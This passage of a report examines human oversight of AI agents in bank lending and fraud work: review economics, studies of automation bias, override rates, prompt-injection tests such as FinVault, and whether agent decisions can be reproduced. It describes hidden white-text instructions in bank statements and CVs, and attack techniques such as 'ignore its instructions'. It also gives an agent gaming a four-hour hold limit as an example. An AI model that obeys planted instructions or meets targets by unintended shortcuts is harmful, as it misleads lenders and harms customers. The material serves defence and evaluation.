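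A bank can make its choice easier to defend by estimating when approval is worth its cost. Let *e* be the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong, *k* the share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches, and *h* the harm that a wrong action does. Let *r* be the cost of the reviewer's time and *d* the expected cost of the delay. Approval beforehand is then worthwhile if

ekh > r + d

The left side is the average harm a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. The examples below use invented figures and assume that reviewers catch half of the mistakes.

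| Proposed action | Share wrong | Harm if wrong | Harm prevented per review | Cost of review and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an instant transfer | 91.7% | $50 | about $23 | about $425 |
| Freeze the account while the transfer is on hold | 10% | $1,000 | $50 | $30 |
| Refuse a loan | 5% | $2,000 | $50 | $30 |

Almost all of the cost of reviewing the first hold comes from delay. If 8.3% of the flagged transfers are fraudulent and each would lose $5,000, letting them through while an analyst reads the file costs an average of about $415 per transfer. Delaying the other two actions costs little because no money leaves in the meantime. On these figures, the bank should let the agent place the hold but require approval for the freeze and the refusal.

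The calculation leaves out the possibility that a reviewer wrongly rejects a justified action, which makes requiring approval less worthwhile. It also doesn't remove a bank's legal duty to involve a person. But it gives an examiner specific assumptions to question, such as whether a wrongful freeze does only $1,000 of harm to a customer with no other account.

The share of mistakes that reviewers catch is likely to be the hardest figure to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If reviewers catch half of the wrongful freezes, each review prevents $50 of harm at a cost of $30. If they catch a fifth, each review prevents only $20 of harm, which is less than it costs, and the bank would need to improve the reviews or reduce what the agent is allowed to freeze.

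## Whether human sign-off improves decisions

Requiring a person to approve an agent's action protects customers only if that person notices and corrects the agent's mistakes. Reviewers can follow a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. They can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer who often disagrees with the machine is therefore not necessarily doing a better job than one who rarely does.

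Most experiments on this question predate AI agents or tested simpler systems, typically a statistical model that gives a score or a yes-or-no recommendation.

### Bankers who could overrule a biased machine

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. In the summer of 2023, each banking professional chose one applicant to lend to from each of 12 pairs.

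The applicants were members of the public who had earlier played a game. Each received the equivalent of €4.30, which was then tripled, and decided how much to send back to the lender. The researchers paid the bankers according to what one of their chosen applicants had sent back, so the bankers had a reason to choose well.

The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group chose without help. Another received recommendations from what the researchers called a fair AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The third received recommendations from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants knew whether their AI took them into account.

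Across lending and hiring, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without an AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men, even though they could overrule it and knew it might lead them to discriminate.

But the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, although the professionals still picked up some of the AI's bias.

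A lending game leaves out much of what an underwriter does. The bankers couldn't open a payslip or call the applicant, and they had to choose one of two people instead of approving or refusing each. The result is better evidence about fairness than about whether an underwriter would notice that an agent had misread a document.

Human oversight had a better effect in a study of recruitment, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). Recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommended candidates raised a measure of gender fairness to 0.791, from at most 0.699 for the AI alone. Recruiters who searched without the AI scored 0.813. The recruiters could improve on the AI's choices because their own were fairer. A bank can't assume that its underwriters' decisions are better than its agent's without comparing them.

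### Accurate advice can change what people care about

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers with no lending experience to predict whether borrowers would repay, and varied how they presented an algorithm's estimate. Some presentations improved the predictions. But in every version, participants couldn't judge how accurate they or the algorithm were, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

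In their later experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), some of the 2,140 lay participants decided whether to grant simulated government loans. Seeing an algorithm's risk estimates made them more reluctant to take risks, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The loan programme was meant to help people as well as recover its money, so more accurate predictions didn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

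Trained underwriters may handle such estimates better than online workers, but a bank should still check whether an agent's reports make its underwriters more cautious. If every report opens with the reasons an applicant might default, underwriters may refuse people they would have approved after reading the same facts in another order.

### Lenders who knew something the model didn't

The strongest evidence for human discretion comes from trade credit, where suppliers let business customers pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company that used a neural network to score these customers and recommend a credit limit for each. They randomly gave half of 428 lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limits and left the platform unchanged for the other half.

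Lenders with the slider began to depart from the recommendations by 18% more than the comparison group. Their customers' payment records and credit scores then improved more. The lenders didn't lend more overall, but moved credit from some customers to others. On average they raised limits by more than they lowered them, which suggests they were finding good customers the model had undervalued as well as avoiding bad ones.

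Credit risk improved only for private companies with neither public accounts nor social media pages. For other customers, the slider made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that lenders helped when they had information that wasn't available to the model. Their notes included messages from customers. In one, the customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had generously given it 45 days.

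Discretion also let lenders pursue other goals. When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risk but saw larger increases in future orders. A supplier might reasonably accept that trade-off, but in a bank the same freedom could lead a loan officer to approve weak applications to meet a sales target.

The experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less. It did not test a machine working alone, because lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendations, and many did. The data cover only October 2018 to February 2019, and the researchers had to infer how lenders used the slider from the amounts they lent. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that provided the platform.

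More recent work on small business loans supports the main result. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender whose officers decide on loans after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when a decision involved more soft information, meaning facts and impressions that don't fit easily into a database. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. According to the study's slides, the lender used only people until 2020 and only AI from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back into the decision.

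Sending every difficult loan to a person may not improve lending decisions. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. People and the algorithm performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex loans, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady.

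Many banks plan to have agents escalate those complex cases. The car loan experiment suggests that this can backfire if the underwriter has only the information the machine used. The nurse's application in the earlier example was worth escalating because an underwriter could open the payslip and see that it covered two weeks, not because her case was complex. A bank should therefore escalate cases where a reviewer could find information that the agent lacks and that is likely to change the decision.

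### What fraud analysts do with a score and an explanation

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts led to opposite conclusions about machine advice. The analysts reviewed past payments to an online retailer, which used a random forest model to give each payment a fraud score. The retailer approved low-scoring payments automatically and declined high-scoring ones. Its analysts normally reviewed the uncertain payments in between, and the researchers drew their cases from these.

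In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues first gave the analysts only the payment data, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six factors that affected the score most, with red for those that raised the suspicion of fraud and green for those that lowered it. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

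In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15% among reviewed payments, showed the analysts more cases, and let them escalate doubtful ones to a senior colleague.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Time, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Time, 15% fraud |
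|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62% | 60 seconds | 77% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 seconds | 82% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 seconds | 81–83% | 58–67 seconds |

In the first experiment, analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy was barely better than chance. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate, and explanations only slowed them down. The second result is more relevant to a bank because analysts who expect fraud to be fairly uncommon may judge payments differently from analysts who see it in half their cases. But both experiments relied on three people, and the data-only stage always came first, so practice may explain some of the later gain in speed.

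Accuracy also makes the second result look better than it was. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves every payment is right 85% of the time, which is more often than the analysts were. With the score, the analysts caught only 49% of the frauds, and 58% of the payments they declined were legitimate. The score mainly helped them decline fewer legitimate payments. It didn't significantly reduce the revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, which Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated from the size of each payment and the cost of each type of mistake.

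Much of the time saved probably came from escalating fewer cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as ten minutes, and the score cut escalations from 5.9% of cases to 2.2%. That alone would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case on average.

The explanations made analysts more confident without improving their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score and 27% to 36% with a genuine explanation. The researchers also tried fake explanations built from random or irrelevant factors, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp. Analysts rated these as poor but made about equally accurate decisions with them as with genuine ones. Analysts' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions.

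The analysts and lenders in these older experiments did not review work by a language-model agent. The experiments therefore can't show how often reviewers would notice something missing from such an agent's summary, so a bank has to test this with its own agent and staff.

### Sending each alert to whoever is likelier to be right

A bank could decide in advance whether the model or a particular analyst should handle each alert, instead of asking an analyst to review the model's decision. Researchers call this learning to defer. Software estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to make a mistake on a case and how much that mistake would cost, then assigns cases to minimize the total expected cost. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds a limit on how many cases each analyst can take.

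Suppose an analyst has time for only one of two alerts, and a mistake on either would cost the same:

| | Model's chance of error | Analyst's chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Alert A | 30% | 10% |
| Alert B | 45% | 40% |

Many banks would give the analyst alert B because the model is less certain about it. The expected number of mistakes would then be 0.70 (0.30 from the model on alert A plus 0.40 from the analyst on alert B). If the analyst takes alert A instead, it falls to 0.55 (0.10 from the analyst plus 0.45 from the model), because she is much better than the model on alert A and only slightly better on alert B.

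The difficulty is estimating how good each analyst is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the basic method needs a human judgement on every case in the training data, but fraud analysts usually see only the cases the model is unsure about. So a bank would first have to pay analysts to review many ordinary payments. *FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset for testing these methods, lets researchers compare ways of assigning alerts, but its analysts are simulated, so it can't show how much a real fraud team would gain.

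### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which Green first circulated in 2021, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then do harm by making it easier to adopt algorithms that are too unreliable or controversial to use without human oversight. He argues that they also let the agency and its vendor blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong.

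Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. A comparable rule for banks would stop managers from giving an error-prone agent access to customers' accounts merely because an analyst will approve each freeze.

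One reply is that oversight can work if the institution designs it well. The trade credit experiment supports this, and so does a field experiment with loan officers by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations instead of automatically accepting them. These results are evidence against the view that reviewers can't help, but they are consistent with Green's demand for evidence because both experiments measured what reviewers did.

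Another reply is that people do more than correct mistakes. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person in an automated process may also be there to justify decisions, treat those affected with dignity or take responsibility. A customer who has lost access to her savings may reasonably want to explain herself to someone, even if that person is no more accurate than the agent. This supports giving customers someone to talk to, but it doesn't necessarily support a sign-off they never hear about. And Green criticises making reviewers responsible for decisions they have no real power to refuse.

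Gaudeul and colleagues take a position between Green and his critics. They want to keep individual reviewers, but also to test the AI for fairness, give staff clear rules on overriding it, and monitor the overrides for bias. In its summary of the experiment, the Commission says human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

Green's argument is strongest against a bank that relies on sign-off to make up for an agent it hasn't tested, and weaker against one that knows how often its agent is wrong and how many of those mistakes its analysts catch. He focused on governments, but a loan applicant usually can't choose or inspect the lender's software either.

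### What review costs

In the earlier example, a million payments produced 10,890 alerts. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 1,815 hours. Only 900 of the alerts are real fraud, so analysts spend about two hours reviewing alerts for each fraud among them.

The ten minutes per case is an assumption, and there is little public data to replace it. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes and states that it has no public source for the figure. Some cases take much longer, so the average in its model is a little over seven minutes, which would bring the total to about 1,300 hours. The analysts in the retailer experiment took around a minute per case, and at that pace the same number of alerts would take less than 250 hours. But they were mostly reading a screen rather than phoning customers, so a bank that budgets one minute per case instead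 of ten would be planning for a different kind of review.

Staffing also needs slack because alerts don't arrive evenly. *PixSim* assigns six analysts to a flow of alerts that would keep five fully occupied. At that ratio, 1,815 hours of work would require about 272 eight-hour shifts instead of 227.

Bankers and vendors also often cite an estimate that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of an agent's costs. In the Business Times opinion article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, for example, an executive at the database company MongoDB uses the estimate to argue that requiring approval too broadly can cancel out the savings from automation. The estimate comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), where it applies to an agent doing a customer service task in banking. McKinsey doesn't show the data or explain how it calculated the share.

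The 70% to 75% is oversight's share of variable costs alone, which rise with the number of cases. Fees for running the language model account for another 20% to 25% of those costs. McKinsey treats computing infrastructure and the engineers who maintain the agent as fixed costs. If a bank's fixed costs equaled its variable costs, oversight would make up 35% to 37.5% of the agent's total running costs.

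McKinsey also doesn't say how many of the customer service agent's cases people reviewed. For a different task, opening accounts for new customers, it expects risk and functional experts to review 10% to 20% of cases. Suppose a bank spends $72 on reviewing 15 out of 100 cases and $28 on other variable costs. Reviewing all 100 at the same cost per case would cost $480, and oversight would be about 94% of variable costs. A bank therefore can't use the published share to work out what it would cost to have a person approve every freeze.

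Agents can save a bank money even if human review makes up most of the remaining cost. In an illustrative example, McKinsey estimates that agents could reduce the cost of opening an account from $50–$150 to $10–$30, including the cost of the people who oversee them.

### When review is likely to help

The experiments most strongly support review by people who have information the model lacks. Reviewers also need authority to act on that information. In the trade credit experiment, many lenders needed the platform's credit report to approve a loan. The researchers gave them more authority with the slider, which let them change the limit within the report instead of having to work around it.

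There is less direct evidence on whether giving reviewers more time helps them catch mistakes, because none of these experiments varied review time. But an analyst probably can't phone a customer or compare a payslip with a bank statement in 50 seconds. A bank could measure the effect of extra time by randomly giving some cases a longer review and comparing the results.

Lu's experiment suggests that encouraging people to disagree can also help, but disagreement doesn't always improve decisions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected a great deal of advice and gained nothing by doing so. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether they had been right. For example, a lender could tell underwriters to override the agent when a document contradicts its summary, and later show them which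 of their overrides turned out well.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Managers often look at how many of an agent's proposals staff reject, because the number is easy to collect. It depends on both the agent's mistakes and the reviewers' own. As before, *e* is the share of wrong proposals and *k* the share of those that reviewers catch. Let *f* be the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly reject. The override rate is then

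ek + (1 − e)f

Very different teams can have the same override rate. Each of these teams reviews 1,000 proposals and rejects 20:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals from the agent | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 80 | 40 |

All three teams report an override rate of 2%, but Team A makes no mistakes in its reviews, Team B misses four out of five wrong proposals, and Team C makes the decisions worse than no review would. Raising the rate wouldn't necessarily improve decisions, since Team C could do it by rejecting another 20 correct proposals.

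Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *ek* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the agent's error rate, *k* is the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of its correct proposals that they wrongly reject. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch half of its mistakes, they have to wrongly reject fewer than about 1% of its correct proposals to improve on the agent alone. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, that limit rises to about 5.6%. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful as the agent improves. Even if review doesn't reduce the number of wrong decisions, a bank may still want it if the mistakes reviewers catch are much more harmful than the ones they make, for example if they prevent wrongly frozen accounts but cause short delays.

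### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

A bank can estimate *k* by planting known errors among the real cases, as Hsu and colleagues propose. For example, it might change the agent's summary to present a two-week payslip as a full month's pay, or to omit a customer's confirmation that is still in the file. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent makes, because a reviewer who spots an absurd income figure may still miss a plausible one.

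The bank needs enough planted errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. If it adds 109 a day, equal to 1% of the 10,890 alerts, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 18 hours, or a little over two analysts' shifts. If reviewers catch three quarters of them, one day's results would put the team's true catch rate between about 66% and 82%, with 95% confidence.

Judging an individual analyst takes much longer. With 227 analysts, each would see only about ten planted errors in a month. After two months, an analyst who has caught 15 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Managers who ranked or punished analysts on such results would mostly be responding to chance.

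Planted errors should also appear when analysts are busiest, because analysts who perform well when it is quiet may miss one stolen payment among hundreds of harmless ones. Stephen T, an independent fraud practitioner who commented on the Financial Stability Board's June draft, warns that criminals could send large numbers of harmless-looking requests to get reviewers used to approving them.

To find mistakes that nobody thought to plant, the bank can have an experienced analyst decide a random sample of real cases again, using the original records and without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. If the second analyst disagrees, somebody has to investigate, because the second analyst may be the one who is wrong. Doing this for many cases gives an estimate of *e* and *f* as well as *k*.

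The sample should include actions the agent carries out alone. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes using random checks to decide which payments a model may approve or block without a person. Analysts resume deciding payments in a given range of scores if the checks show that the model gets too many of them wrong, or if there are too few recent checks to tell.

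These checks use up some of the time that automation saves. Deng tested the method on three sets of financial data with simulated checks. In one of them, the software handled 81.3% of cases automatically, but people still reviewed 43.1% of all cases, and more than half of those reviews were checks on decisions the software had already made. Deng also proves that past checks can't guarantee today's error rate unless the bank assumes a limit on how quickly fraud changes. Checking fewer automated decisions would save more time, but a bank that checks too few may rely on outdated results.

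A bank can check whether overrides were right, but in lending it sees repayments only on the loans it grants. If it judges its underwriters by repayments alone, it will notice when they are too generous but miss most cases where they are too strict.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that when people dispute which outcome is fair, it is hard to show that a machine wrongly influenced the reviewer. A bank can avoid some of this difficulty by recording factual mistakes separately from judgements. A second reviewer can look up whether a payslip covers two weeks or a month. But two careful underwriters may disagree about whether a nurse who has just changed jobs is a good enough risk, which depends partly on the lender's policy.

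## Whether an agent stays within its authority and leaves a record that can be checked

A bank that lets an agent act without human sign-off gives up the chance to catch a mistake before it affects the customer. It then relies on the agent taking only the actions the bank meant to allow, and on a record that lets someone find and correct mistakes months later. But researchers have got agents to break financial rules in simulations, and experiments suggest that a bank may be unable to reproduce an agent's past decision even if the bank itself has changed nothing.

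### Reaching a goal by a step nobody intended

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a bank manager wants faster fraud investigations and tells the agent that no payment may stay on hold for more than four hours. On a busy evening, the agent could meet the target by releasing every payment after three hours and 59 minutes, or by cancelling each hold and placing a new one to restart the clock. The manager didn't forbid either step because she hadn't thought of them.

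The gym-booking assistant in the earlier example took a shortcut of this kind, and DBS's data chief worries that bank agents will do the same. According to press reports in September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Several agents can also produce a result that no one intended, even when each stays within its authority. *From Tasks to Teams*, which proposes a way to audit groups of finance agents, lists hazards such as out-of-date information and race conditions, where the result depends on which agent acts first. For example, one agent might lift a freeze on an account after the customer confirms a payment, and another, still working from that morning's file, might freeze it again.

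### Instructions hidden in a document

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one body of text. A lending agent's input might be the lender's instructions, followed by the application form and then the text of the attached bank statements.

Suppose an applicant adds a line to a PDF bank statement, in white letters on a white background, claiming that a branch has verified her income as €4,000 a month and telling the agent to recommend approval. The software that extracts the text ignores its colour, so the model receives the line with the rest of the statement and may follow it. An underwriter who opens the same PDF can't see the line. She can notice that the visible deposits don't add up to €4,000, but only if she checks them.

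Job applicants already hide text in this way. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reproduces six cases based on hidden text in real CVs, most of it in white or low-contrast letters. In four of them, the hidden text was a list of skills, a description of a senior engineering job, a copy of the employer's requirements or a professional certificate. These additions are false or unproven claims rather than orders to the model. The cases don't show how common the practice is among loan applicants, who have just as strong a motive.

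A lender can check a document for hidden text before the agent reads it. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a prototype tool for this and reports a very low false-alarm rate. The lender could also turn each page into an image and give the agent only the text a person could see. Neither measure would stop an applicant from making a false claim in visible text.

Prompt injection is most dangerous when the agent can act on the planted instruction. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how an attack on the language model can end in an unauthorised transaction. It mainly discusses agents that shop or control digital wallets, but a bank's account system could have the same weakness if it checks an agent's credentials without checking why the agent sent the order.

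### What tests of financial agents have found

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 31 simulated financial settings, each with a database the agent could change, compliance rules and an audit log. Compliance professionals and security researchers identified 107 weaknesses and prepared eight attacks on each, one per technique, for a total of 856. The attacker might tell the agent to ignore its instructions, pose as someone in authority or ask the agent to play a role. An attack counted as successful only if it led to a violation defined in advance, such as an approval that the rules forbade.

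The table gives the results for six of the models. The last column shows the share of weaknesses that at least one of the eight techniques exploited.

| Model | All attacks | Money-laundering and compliance cases | Credit cases | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 52.1% | 41.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 25.0% | 26.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 34.9% | 12.0% | 57.9% |
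| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 28.1% | 15.2% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 14.1% | 2.7% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 26.2% |

The last column is a better guide to the risk from a persistent fraudster, who can try another approach when one fails. Only 6.7% of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but at least one technique worked on more than a quarter of the weaknesses.

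The low credit figures appear to cover more than lending, which Yang and colleagues suggest is harder to attack because its rules are more explicit. Their appendix lists seven scenarios under credit, and only two, personal loans and commodity trade finance, clearly concern lending. The others include insurance claims, investment advice and employee share schemes. The percentages are consistent with all seven being counted, so 2.7% is not a reliable failure rate for a loan agent.

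Yang and colleagues also tested separate models that screen requests for attacks. LLaMA Guard 4 caught the most attacks, 61.1%, but also flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. If 100 of 100,000 loan applications contained an attack, a filter with those rates would catch about 61 of them and wrongly flag about 29,900 legitimate ones.

An attacker can manipulate an agent by giving it false information instead of instructions. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested trading agents and found that attacks using false information succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with only 14% for injected commands. In lending, an agent that ignores every hidden command could still accept a forged payslip and approve the loan without exceeding its authority. To prevent this, the lender has to check the income with the employer or another independent source.

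*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, an older test of agents that read untrusted text. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they resembled the task the user had set. This is a problem for lenders, because an injected instruction to record an income as verified looks like a loan agent's normal work, and would be much harder to recognise than an instruction to email the customer database to a stranger.

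### How far the results apply to a bank

These tests measure the share of attacks that succeed, not the share of a bank's cases that go wrong. If 100 loan applications each contained an attack, about seven attacks would succeed against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50 against Qwen3-Max, based on the average rates in *FinVault*. A bank rarely knows how many attacks it receives, because it doesn't notice some of the successful ones.

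A bank's actual rate could be lower than in the simulations, because Yang and colleagues gave the main models basic prompts without extra security measures, and a bank could add checks on documents and payments. The rate could also be higher, because the simulated attackers used a fixed set of attacks, while a criminal can study one bank's procedures and keep adjusting. Production systems are also larger and more complicated than a test database. The models in *FinVault* date from 2025 or earlier, so a bank needs to test the model it uses.

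*MortarBench* (2026), a test for mortgage agents, protects the privacy of real applicants by using invented bank statements. These match 300 real statements in how often people receive wages, pay rent or buy cryptocurrency, and in the average amounts. But statements with realistic averages may still lack the unusual combinations that mislead an agent, such as a change of employer mid-month.

*FinVault* and *Fake News, Real Crashes* are also about attackers and provide little information about how often an agent takes an unintended step on an honest customer's case. A bank can look for such steps by running an agent on ordinary cases in a copy of its systems, with every tool working, and comparing everything the agent changed with what the bank meant to allow.

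### Why a missing permission protects better than an instruction

If an agent doesn't have permission to freeze accounts, the account system will refuse its request whatever the model's reasoning, whereas an instruction not to freeze them works only if the model follows it every time. A missing permission is also much easier to test, because a bank can try to freeze an account with the agent's credentials and confirm that the system refuses. Testing an instruction takes many runs. If 3,000 runs produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At a bank with 115,900 flagged payments a day, as in the earlier example, that would be up to about 116 violations a day. The real figure could be higher, since attackers will look for cases the bank didn't test.

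Engineers can also remove a written limit by accident. The loan experiment in *Janus* (2026) uses one agent to extract the details of an application and another to recommend a decision. One version of the second agent's instructions states that the lender makes personal loans of up to €5,000, and another omits that sentence. Because the sentence was also the only part of the instructions that specified euro cents as the unit for amounts, a third version restores the unit without the limit. An engineer shortening a real prompt could delete both pieces of information without noticing. If the payout system itself rejected loans above €5,000, the limit would still apply after the edit.

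Limiting an agent's permissions protects only against the actions it isn't allowed to take. An agent that is only allowed to make recommendations can still recommend a wrongful refusal after misreading a document or following a hidden instruction. If a clerk then approves the recommendation without checking it, the applicant loses the loan even though every permission worked as intended.

### When a provider changes the model

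When a customer complains or an examiner asks, the bank may have to explain what its agent did months earlier. Han's four studies test rerunning the case as a way to do this. They appear in a single-author preprint from August 2026 and mostly use small samples, so they are better evidence that certain failures can happen than of how often they happen.

In the first study, Han gave 32 invented cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The cases were split evenly between credit, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio rebalancing, and each release handled every case three times. The second release's usual decisions matched the first's in all 32 cases. The third and fourth each differed from the first in three cases, though not the same three. Every change was towards caution, such as holding shares instead of buying them.

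The later decisions may have been better, but rerunning the case on the new release would no longer show why a bank had made the original decision, even if the bank had kept the application and its own instructions.

Asking the provider to keep an old version available may not be enough to reproduce a decision. A model's temperature setting controls the randomness in its answers, and a bank can make results more repeatable by setting it to zero, but Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that do this. Even with temperature at zero and a dated version, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its usual decision in one of 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, on its default settings, did so in one of 960, turning a clear credit approval into a referral to a person. A small Llama model on a local computer, with temperature at zero, repeated its decision in all 320 runs. Han presents the two departures as proof that repetition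 isn't guaranteed, not as estimates of an error rate.

One provider's update could affect many lenders at once. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two automated underwriting systems handled 77.7% to 90.0% of automated decisions each year, which shows how heavily lenders can come to depend on the same few systems. These systems aren't language-model agents, and the data don't show that any lender lost the ability to reconstruct a decision.

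### When the bank rearranges its agents

Han's second study kept the model and the cases the same but changed how many agents worked on each case. With one agent, a single model call made the decision. With ten, some agents extracted facts or policy rules, others assessed risks from what those agents reported, and a last agent decided. At temperature zero, each arrangement always repeated its decisions, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

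A bank that adds a "risk agent" to improve its reports may therefore be changing its lending policy. The study doesn't isolate the reason, because adding agents also changed the number of model calls and the amount of text. The agents' roles may also have mattered, since an agent told to look for risks will probably find some.

A chain of agents also makes a decision harder to reconstruct. Suppose the first agent misreads the nurse's two-week payslip from the earlier example and reports an income of €1,400 a month. The second calculates that she can't afford the loan, and the third refuses it. The third agent's explanation may accurately describe the report it received, but only the first agent's output shows where the mistake arose, so the lender has to keep what each agent passed to the next.

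### A refusal that the new model would not repeat

The third study used logistic regression, an ordinary statistical model, instead of an agent, so randomness and chains of agents couldn't cause the problem. Han trained two versions on real applications for home equity credit, the first on 5,808 applications and the second on 7,745, with the same code and cut-offs. Han then compared their decisions on 1,937 other applications.

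The model gave each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.45 led to approval, one of 0.55 or more led to refusal, and anything in between went to a person. One applicant's score fell from 0.5580 in the old version to 0.5488 in the new one:

0.5580 − 0.5488 = 0.0092

The old score was only 0.0080 above the refusal cut-off, so a fall of 0.0092 took it below. The old version would have refused the applicant, and the new one would have referred the applicant to a person. Both versions would have refused an applicant whose score fell by the same amount, from 0.5700 to 0.5608.

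The decision changed for 23 of the 1,937 applicants, or about 1.2%. All 23 had started within 0.0161 of a cut-off. The two versions ranked applicants by risk almost equally well, so a lender that compared only overall performance would have seen no reason for concern.

If that lender kept only the new version, it couldn't use that version to explain the old refusal, because the new version referred the applicant instead of refusing. With the old version, Han could reproduce the score of 0.5580 and test the stated reasons by changing one factor at a time. Each of three such changes brought the score below 0.55, as expected if the stated reasons were correct.

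A lender can easily store a copy of a logistic regression, but it usually can't store a model that runs on a provider's computers. The lender can reduce this problem by having the agent extract the facts and leaving the final decision to a rule or scoring model it keeps. An examiner could then compare the extracted income with the payslip and repeat the final calculation without the language model. If reconstructing a decision matters and the provider won't preserve the model, Han recommends giving the agent less authority or running a model locally.

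### Consistent decisions that don't tell applicants apart

Consistency alone doesn't show that an agent is considering each case. In the fourth study, Han gave small Llama models 32 of the real credit applications. The old statistical model would have refused 12, referred ten and approved ten. With temperature at zero, one Llama model working as a single agent approved all 32 and produced exactly the same record every time it repeated a case.

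Larger groups of agents also gave almost every applicant the same answer. With 50 agents and no temperature setting, the smaller Llama model usually refused 30 of the 32 applicants, while the larger one usually referred 30. Such uniform answers aren't much use for deciding who should get a loan. Disagreement with the statistical model doesn't prove a mistake, though, because that model isn't always right.

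These models were far less capable than the leading ones, and 32 applications can't show how a bank's agent would perform. But the problem with measuring consistency applies to any model, because a system that approves everyone always gets a perfect consistency score. A lender should also test its agent on pairs of applications that call for different decisions, such as two that are identical except that one payslip covers a month and the other two weeks.

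### Why an agent's stated reasons may be wrong

An agent can explain a refusal clearly, but the explanation is also text generated by the language model. It may omit something that influenced the decision or misstate a factor's effect.

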